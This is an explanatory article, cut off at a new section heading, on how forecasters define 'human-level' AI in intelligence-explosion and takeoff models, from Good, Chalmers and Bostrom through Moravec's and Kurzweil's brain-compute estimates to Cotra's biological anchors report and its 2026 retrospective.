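# Human-level AI thresholds in intelligence-explosion and takeoff models

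## What takeoff models are and where the human level enters them

Takeoff models forecast how fast artificial intelligence will improve once AI systems can do the work of the people who build them. The takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some models are short philosophical arguments, and others are sets of equations or computer simulations. Each needs a starting point for the takeoff, which in most models is some version of "human-level" AI. One forecaster may call a machine human-level when it has as much computing power as a brain, another when it can do a certain share of the mental tasks that people do, and a third when an AI company could lose its whole research staff without slowing down. A forecast of two years from human-level AI to superintelligence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster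 used.

Most takeoff models rest on a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, and the better systems then do more of the research or do it faster. If the loop is strong enough, it produces an intelligence explosion, a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) roughly quantify this as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. The human level matters because the number and speed of human researchers have historically limited the pace of AI progress.

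The worry dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments). The idea of the loop came from I. J. Good, a British statistician.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine can design a machine better than any that people could design. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, the machine it can design is better than itself. The successor can do the same, and human intelligence falls far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent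 machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good did not state the step about who designed the first machine. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied it in *The Singularity* (2010), where he rebuilt the argument as numbered premises to see what an opponent would have to deny. This exposed two assumptions. The first is that the machines actually use their ability to design successors, which a war, a ban or unwillingness could prevent. The argument depends mostly on the second, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

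The thesis may be false. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains level off about 21% above the starting point. Every machine is better than its maker, as Good said, but there is no explosion. Much of the later modelling examines whether gains from AI research would shrink in this way, and several models reduce the question to a single number, r, the returns to software research.

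### Whether the threshold must lie above the best human

Good's threshold requires a machine to far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one of those activities, designing machines. A system that was better than any engineer at building AI would start the same sequence, even if it was very bad at law and poetry.

Good had set a lower bar in earlier papers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the explosion starts from a machine "good enough" to work on designing a better one, with no mention of the cleverest man. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of an infant Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. The explosion in this version begins at the top of the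 human range rather than above it.

Good's higher threshold of 1965 makes his argument easier to defend, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity lacks no skill it needs to design its successor. Anyone who sets the threshold lower has to show that the missing skills do not matter, or that people can keep supplying them without becoming the slowest part of the process. Ultraintelligence is therefore sufficient for Good's loop, and very probably more than the loop requires. The AI theorist Yudkowsky opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph and devotes a separate section to the minimal conditions that could start an explosion.

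Chalmers went further and removed general intelligence from the argument. The argument needs only a self-amplifying capacity, meaning one where systems with more of it are better at creating systems with still more. Programming ability is one candidate. Other abilities then rise to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, which is more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. On this view the path "need not start at the human level". But Chalmers cautioned that humans are the clearest known case of a system able to amplify intelligence, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent can do it. This is a good reason to put the threshold near human ability, since people can do AI research and nobody knows how much less ability would suffice.

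### Chalmers's three levels and Bostrom's curve

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The paper gives these definitions, though a critic who had heard the argument as a talk complained, in a piece published by IEET, that Chalmers refused to define the terms. The definitions matter because Good's reasoning covers only the step from AI+ to AI++. An average human cannot design an AI system, so a machine of average intelligence does not start the loop merely by existing.

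Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on a different premise, that people will build the first human-level machine by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can refine the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Emulating a brain neuron by neuron does not look extendible, because a more faithful copy would be no more intelligent than the original brain. Emulations could still help by running on faster hardware or in large clusters, but reaching AI+ would require another method.

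The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that for any scale on which it succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Claims about proportionate gains therefore have a definite meaning only relative to a particular scale.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws takeoff as a curve of machine capability over time. The takeoff begins when a machine reaches the "human baseline", the effective intellectual ability of a representative adult who can use the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. Bostrom fixes this baseline at its 2014 level, so it does not move if people later become more capable. The "civilization baseline" is higher and equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. The takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", which is vastly above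 the civilization baseline.

As it improves, the system may also pass the "crossover", the point beyond which its further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from the work of others. This need not happen when the system reaches the human baseline, which measures its abilities and not how much it contributes to its own improvement. A machine could equal a typical adult and still contribute almost nothing to its own development.

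*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for a 2014 reading group on the book, gives an example of a useful product that is far from crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to notice. To reach crossover, Google's products would have to supply most of what its employees need for their work. How abruptly AI development reaches crossover is disputed. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* argues that the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress could be biggest and most sudden in software, because improvements there can be used in further research soonest. It places chip technology second and chip production third.

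For the speed of the takeoff Bostrom offers a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

In Bostrom's expression, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom calls the expression qualitative because intelligence, effort and recalcitrance have no agreed units, but it can still distinguish some cases. If a fixed group of people supplies the effort and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows linearly. Well past the crossover, when the system drives most of its own improvement, effort grows with the system's intelligence. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential.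 If recalcitrance rises in the same proportion, the two effects cancel and growth is linear again.

Bostrom expected the effort put into improving a system to rise around the human level, as investors took notice and the system began to contribute to the work. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might fall at the same point. For example, the first brain emulation may need halls full of scanning machines, while improving an existing emulation only requires changing software. Bostrom therefore thought a slow takeoff (decades or centuries) was improbable, and a moderate one (months or years) or a fast one (minutes to days) was more likely.

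The weak point is the assumption that easy gains will still be available when a machine reaches human level. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* asked why a human-level machine that could read very quickly would not have read most of the internet before reaching that level. Developers would likewise have bought cheap hardware earlier. The development of language models supports this objection, since they learned from very large amounts of internet text long before anyone proposed calling them human-level. The objection does not affect the other half of the case, that effort grows after the crossover, and later takeoff models concentrate on that half.

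### Timelines and takeoffs

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach the human-level threshold, while a takeoff forecast covers what happens afterward. Bostrom insists on separating the two because a person can believe both that human-level AI is very far off and that superintelligence will follow it within days.

In 1962 Good guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. Both guesses were wrong, but the errors are not evidence about how fast an explosion would go, so it is useful to treat timing and speed separately. Chalmers was more careful about timing. He gave somewhat more than even odds of human-level AI before 2100 and said he would be surprised if it came by 2040. For the later steps he stipulates "within decades" and adds that "within years" would not be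 unreasonable.

Yudkowsky published a very simple takeoff model in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. It is a version of an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. The model assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once machines as able as people take over the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the number of doublings is infinite. Chalmers notes that physical limits would intervene well before then. The model still contains a threshold (human equivalence), a mechanism and a duration, and the duration is four years whether machines reach human equivalence in 2000 or 2100.

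A timeline forecast ends at the human-level threshold and a takeoff forecast starts there, so the choice of threshold affects both. Suppose AI matches the average adult in 2030 and the best human in 2035, and is vastly superior to everyone in 2037. A forecaster who sets the threshold at the average adult reports a timeline ending in 2030 and a seven-year takeoff. Another who sets it at the best human reports a timeline ending in 2035 and a two-year takeoff, even though both expect the same events on the same dates. Takeoff durations are comparable only when they are measured from the same starting point.

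### Choices inside the phrase "human level"

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom leave modellers with several decisions, the first being which human to use as the standard. An average adult is the natural standard for effects on the labour market. Bostrom describes a moderate takeoff in which cheap digital workers flood that market over years, and they need not be brilliant to do so. For the feedback loop, the standard has to be someone who can do AI research, and the best researchers are a better guide than the typical citizen.

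Thresholds also differ in how many people the machine has to match. Good's definition compares it with one person at a time, but organisations design AI systems, and outperforming each member of a laboratory individually is easier than outperforming the whole laboratory. Copying the machine narrows this gap. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level in AI research at running costs like those of present systems, the computing power available to a single leading developer today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies employ thousands of people. Millions of copies would not do a thousand times as much work, however, because they would duplicate one another's efforts and compete for the chips needed to run experiments. AI may therefore match a whole field soon after it matches one expert, and how soon depends on how much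 duplication and competition for chips hold the copies back.

The range of tasks a threshold covers matters as much. Chan and colleagues think that companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies have unmatched data on how they do it. If so, a threshold that covers only AI research would be reached earlier than one that covers all cognitive work, perhaps by years, but takeoff would start from a less capable system. A system can be excellent at AI research and poor at biology, because progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

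Forecasters defining human-level AI most easily forget to specify its cost. In August 1962, B. V. Bowden argued on British television that a machine only as clever as a person would not be worth building, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a bad buy, but argued that at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. Today, a system that matches a good researcher but costs a hundred times the researcher's salary to run would replace hardly anyone, despite passing a test of ability. Chan and colleagues therefore include a running cost in their condition, which none of the older definitions does.

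| Threshold | Standard of comparison | Range of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Far above the cleverest person | All intellectual activities | Not part of the definition |
| AI (Chalmers) | Average human | General intelligence | Not part of the definition |
| AI+ (Chalmers) | Above the most intelligent human | General intelligence | Not part of the definition |
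| Human baseline (Bostrom) | Representative adult with the tools of 2014 | General intellectual ability | Not part of the definition |
| Civilization baseline (Bostrom) | All of humanity combined | General intellectual ability | Not part of the definition |
| Expert-level AI research (Chan and colleagues) | Human experts | AI research and development | Similar to running today's systems |

### How wide the human range is

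Choosing an average or an exceptional human as the threshold hardly affects a forecast if machines go from the level of the dullest person to that of the cleverest in a few months, but it dominates the forecast if they take decades. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow takeoff in which fifty years pass between the first AI of average human intelligence and the time when no person is smarter than the machines. During those years, people could work with AI systems as equals and test and reprogram them.

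Yudkowsky holds that the range of human intelligence is narrow. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, a village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side, though people think of them as the two ends. Their brains are about the same size and have the same architecture. An AI could therefore look stupid for a long time and then pass every human in quick succession. Brundage (2015), reviewing *Superintelligence*, notes that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky on this point. Good had the same idea in 1962, when he estimated that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that going from the baby to the baby Newton would add only "a further small percentage".

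The record on particular tasks counts against this. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence about AI progress, has gathered data on how long machines took to get from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best. On some tasks, this took a long time. Chess programs were playing in amateur tournaments by the late 1960s, but it was about thirty years before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

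The two sides are partly measuring different things. Yudkowsky's claim is about how alike human brains are, while the histories record how long engineers needed to raise performance at a task. A small difference between brains can correspond to a large difference in results, especially when one person has practised for twenty years and another has not. The chess record is good evidence that similarity between brains does not guarantee that machines will cross the human range quickly. It is weaker evidence about general systems in the middle of a takeoff, because the time a crossing takes also depends on how fast computing power and research effort are growing, and a takeoff would change those growth rates. The history of a single game also doesn't show the size of the gap that matters most for the feedback loop, which is between a competent AI researcher and an outstanding one. Until somebody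 measures that gap, modelers who start from "a human researcher" should specify how capable that researcher is.

### Computing power, software efficiency and effective compute

Many modellers count computation instead of using a scale of intelligence. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. A training run produces an AI model by adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit data, and the size of the run is the total number of FLOP it uses. AI capability also depends on algorithms, data and training methods, which improve over time. Software efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of computing yields. Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by software efficiency relative to some base year.

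Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year. Two years later, it can afford four times as much computing, and its software is three times as efficient. The new run uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP but achieves a result that would have taken 12 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old software. Effective compute has grown twelvefold, slightly more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). If the company had bought no new chips, its software would have needed to become twelve times as efficient to reach the same point. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better software on a fixed stock of chips. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* forecasts that hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems would compress a decade of progress in algorithms, more than five orders of magnitude, into a year or less.

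Efficiency feeds back into research because it also determines how many AI workers a company can run. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the relation that recent models use, L = C × A, where L is the amount of AI labour, C the computing power devoted to it and A the efficiency of the AI. If a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, doubling A lets it run 2,000 on the same chips, and those researchers then work on doubling A again.

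Counting workers avoids the trouble that Chalmers had with scales, but it changes the subject somewhat. Ord points out that a model in which only efficiency grows describes a "labour explosion", with more and more researchers who are no cleverer than the first. Real systems could also improve in quality, so Ord regards such a model as something of a lower bound. The human level has two roles in these equations. It marks the start of the takeoff, and it is the unit of labour, because L counts machines as equivalents of a human researcher, which presupposes a machine that can do the researcher's job. Other forecasters have used FLOP to define the human level itself, by estimating how much computing a brain does.

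## Brain-based thresholds from Moravec to the biological anchors report

The oldest numerical threshold for human-level AI is a computer that performs as many operations per second as a human brain. A forecaster who uses it needs to estimate how much computing a brain does and how fast computers are getting cheaper, and can do both without understanding how intelligence works.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates

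Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, revised his estimate of the brain's computing power several times between the 1970s and the 1990s. He began making these estimates because the computers in his laboratory were far too slow even for simple stereoscopic vision. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' machines could do.

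Moravec later switched to a method that starts from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose function is well understood. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he notes that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³, but neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

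Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess with the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

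Moravec's threshold included a price: he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to do what a person can do. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to match them by 2030. The 2010 date, sometimes quoted as his forecast for human-level AI, referred to the hardware. By 1998 his estimate for the brain was ten times higher, but computer prices were falling faster, and he expected cheap machines of sufficient power in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots*, he allowed more time for the robots themselves, expecting one with human-level intelligence by 2040, though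 the article's subheading gives 2050.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed a higher figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He found that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. According to an online discussion, *Ray Kurzweil's 'Law of Accelerating Returns'*, he reached a similar number, 2 × 10¹⁶, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 firings a second. He also scaled up from models of the auditory cortex and the cerebellum, which gave only 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

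According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the book forecasts that a machine will pass a Turing test (holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human's) by 2029, and that the "singularity", a much larger disruption of human society, will come around 2045. In 2009, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the next year, gave a probability distribution for roughly human-level AI with a mean of 2028, close to the book's date for the Turing test.

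The hardware forecasts were fairly good. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, can perform about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second, which matches Moravec's figure at twice the price he forecast. But the card alone is not a human-level AI, because that also requires a program, which the forecasts did not cover.

### From running a brain to training one

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the main mistake in the older forecasts was underestimating how much computing it takes to find the program, which led them to put human-level AI too early. In machine learning, developers find the program by training, so Cotra replaced the FLOP per second needed to run a brain with the total FLOP needed to train a system of comparable power. The resulting draft report,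 *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), became one of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s.

TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defines as AI with as much impact on the world as the industrial revolution. More precisely, it makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. TAI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, unlike human-level AI, which usually means a program that can do everything a person can do, equally well. A transformative system could be superhuman at some tasks and fall short at others, and Cotra thought it could be somewhat less capable overall than a person. A "virtual human", able to do remote work about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a human worker, would be enough but might be more than was needed.

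*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) gave a 13% chance that cheap AI would be able to replace human labour fully, or have a comparable effect, by 2070. They gave TAI by the same year a chance of under 4%, although the tournament's threshold for it was only 15% annual growth in world output. Their forecasts therefore imply that human-level AI, if it arrived by 2070, would probably not have produced explosive growth by then.

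Cotra estimates the year when a developer could afford to train a single model that, copied widely, would transform the economy. She chose this as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) because trends in computing are measurable. TAI could come earlier from a collection of specialised systems, or later if suitable training data were lacking.

### The brain estimate

The starting point is an estimate by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith in the *Brain computation report*, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. One scales up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Another counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.

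Cotra explained to Filan where the central figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes from. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing counts as one to ten FLOP. The brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so activity inside a neuron would change the total only if it took over a thousand times as much computing as a synapse firing. People who think the brain does much more computing than this have to say where it happens. Carlsmith looked into many candidates and found most of them implausible.

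Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2015 that running the brain's algorithms takes at least 10²¹ FLOP per second, and concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* disputes Dettmers's derivation of that number, and its author added in December 2025 that he was more confident of the rebuttal than ever. The gap between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ is a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, cheaper hardware alone would take 50 years to close it.

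In Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, the brain estimate is the threshold. Carlsmith's estimate, written for Open Philanthropy, instead helps to estimate how much computation training a system would require. Cotra used it this way after raising it tenfold, to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A transformative model might need only a tenth of a brain's computing power, since it need not do everything a brain does, but human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, often by a couple of orders of magnitude. A camera, for example, has fewer pixels than an eye and costs far more to make.

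The comparison with other technologies is questionable. In a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph notes that Cotra's reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same penalty twenty years earlier or later.

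### The six anchors

Cotra used six "biological anchors", each a different hypothesis about how much training a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020. For three of them, the neural network anchors, she assumed that the model would resemble existing neural networks. Networks of that kind running on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training cost is then

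training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes the model to process as much data as a person does in a second. H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a change to the model has improved or worsened it. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples. Past machine-learning results suggest that α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

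Cotra was most uncertain about H, the horizon length. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a company might have to wait years, so each example takes far more compute. Cotra therefore considered short horizons (1 to 1,000 subjective seconds), medium horizons (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long horizons (12 days to 32 years). The typical long horizon is one subjective year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, 3 × 10¹⁴ examples of that length take about 10³⁸ FLOP, which is Cotra's median for this anchor.

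A transformative model may need long-horizon training if it has to be good at learning complex new skills over months, because evolution selected for that ability over whole lifetimes. But short-horizon training may teach most of what a model needs for longer tasks. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for nearly all of the training compute.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
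|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing done by one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-level computing, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
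| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computing done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over a billion seconds (about 32 years), or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because artificial systems learn much more slowly than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Children may also inherit useful assumptions from evolution, such as what a face looks like. The resulting 10²⁷ FLOP was not much more than companies could already afford. Cotra reasoned that if so little were enough, somebody would probably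 have done it already, so she cut off the low end of the distribution, which raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second. She also assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought engineers could do better than natural selection, which used larger populations than necessary and had noisy signals of success, but she did not lower the estimate, to compensate for anything she had missed.

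The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than among all possible brains. The human genome contains about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, far fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design something so compact. Mice have genomes of about the same size, so if the hypothesis were right, about $2 million of computing should have been enough to train a small model that learns new video games as quickly as a person, but nobody had trained one.

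The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and the combined distribution about 22. Cotra set the weights by judgement. She regarded the long-horizon network as the "naive" default and gave an 80% probability that it, or something needing less compute, would work. One consideration in its favour was that the framework implied 2020 models should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which did not seem obviously wrong.

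### Spending, hardware and algorithms

To turn FLOP into dates, Cotra forecast when a developer could afford each amount. She assumed the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending would then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years, levelling off after six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and could save at most two to five orders of magnitude in total.

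Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives the resulting probability of TAI as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting false precision. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040.

Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into the same model and got a median of about 2090. They expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years and hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years. Their forecasts also proved wrong sooner than Cotra's. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but developers had already spent more than that by 2023. The exercise shows how much the model's output depends on growth rates, even when the estimate of what training requires stays the same.

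### Yudkowsky's objection and the defence of the anchors

Yudkowsky criticised the method itself in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a brain and a computer program can reach the same result by different processes, so the amount of computation one uses does not necessarily indicate how much the other needs. This applies even more to evolution, which was a blind search with no pressure to save computation. He also argued that the computation AI requires depends on what its designers know, which can change suddenly, so extrapolating a smooth trend in algorithms leaves out the discovery of an entirely new approach. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), found these two arguments the most persuasive.

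Yudkowsky also argued that the error made Cotra's median too late. Even if deep learning would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, he reasoned, researchers had thirty years to find a better method and probably would.

Shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered sceptics of the report in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the anchors useful as limits. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, and if it would work at some cost, AI should arrive by the time that cost is affordable, however little the model resembles a brain. Yudkowsky's point about biology does not refute this argument, because a limit need not describe how people will build AI. But if the anchors set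 an upper limit on the date, the 2050 median is harder to defend as a best guess, because the limit is a reason to expect AI earlier. Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of TAI in the near term, when obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and understated it later on, when other routes would have had time to develop.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that, despite its detail, the model largely amounted to an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If computing gets cheap enough, even simulating evolution becomes affordable. Nostalgebraist also noted that the forecast of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper on image classifiers, which later proved more important than the main objection.

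### The 2026 retrospective

Alexander revisited the subject in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Cotra had been right that more computing would drive AI progress, and close to right about spending and hardware prices. She left out the growing length of training runs, but her larger error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while the measured figure was about 200%, or a tripling. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 4,000.

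Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress towards a transformative model to be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark. Most of the shortfall was therefore already in the source's rate, and the forecast would have been much too slow even without her adjustment. Correcting it also requires raising her caps on total progress. Under the medium-horizon anchor, for instance, she allowed algorithms to reduce the computing needed by at most a factor of a thousand, a limit that a yearly tripling of efficiency would reach in a little over six years.

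With the updated growth rates, the median is 2030. Crox obtained this date from Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which adds AI's own contribution to research and had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The result therefore doesn't test Cotra's original model alone, but Alexander judges that correcting only the algorithmic rate would have brought her very close. This is good evidence that the slow algorithmic progress Cotra assumed explains most of the late date. It is not yet evidence that 2030 is right, because the date agrees with what forecasters believed in early 2026, and they could be wrong.

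Alexander also thinks the change of approach Yudkowsky predicted had not happened by then, because training with more computing power still brought predictable gains and the newer practice of letting models compute for longer before answering was too small a change to count. Yet Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, because his argument required only a new method or faster progress with the existing one.

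Alexander is less convincing on the horizon anchors. He considers the shortest one ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds, and most that take minutes, without being transformative. But Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a model needs for feedback during training, whereas the tests Alexander cites measure the length of tasks it can complete after training. A model trained mostly on short examples may still learn to do long tasks, which is what the short-horizon hypothesis proposes. He is more convincing when he argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the forecast.

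### Training runs and the anchors

Google's language model PaLM, trained in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to Epoch AI, had already passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human childhood and youth. xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest 2025 models with public estimates, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times that figure. Developers rarely publish such numbers, and the largest runs of 2026 are harder to estimate. If training compute has kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch's data, those runs would reach roughly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of the year.

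Comparing these numbers directly with the table understates AI progress, because Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms. If software efficiency has tripled every year since then, it is now about a thousand times higher, and a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is equivalent to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is far above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ and within a factor of about three of the short-horizon anchor's median. At Cotra's assumed rate of 30% a year, the same run would be equivalent to only about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, just above the lifetime anchor's median. Even at the faster rate, the run is about four orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon anchor, which carries the most weight.

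Training runs beyond the lifetime anchor have not yet produced TAI as Cotra defined it, since the world economy is not doubling every two and a half years. This counts against the hypothesis that machines learn nearly as efficiently as children, but Cotra gave that hypothesis a probability of only 5%, so removing it would barely change her forecast. The forecast would change more if runs passed the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP and growth still did not change. Half of the short-horizon hypothesis's probability, about ten percentage points of Cotra's original distribution, would then have to move to higher amounts of computing or to the possibility that none of the anchors is right.

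That test is slow, because companies need time to put a new model to work before its effects show up in growth statistics. It also gives little information about when AI can take over AI research, because a model could do that work inside a few companies, and start a takeoff, while the rest of the economy was still growing at its usual rate.

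## How fast AI software becomes more efficient and how that moves the date

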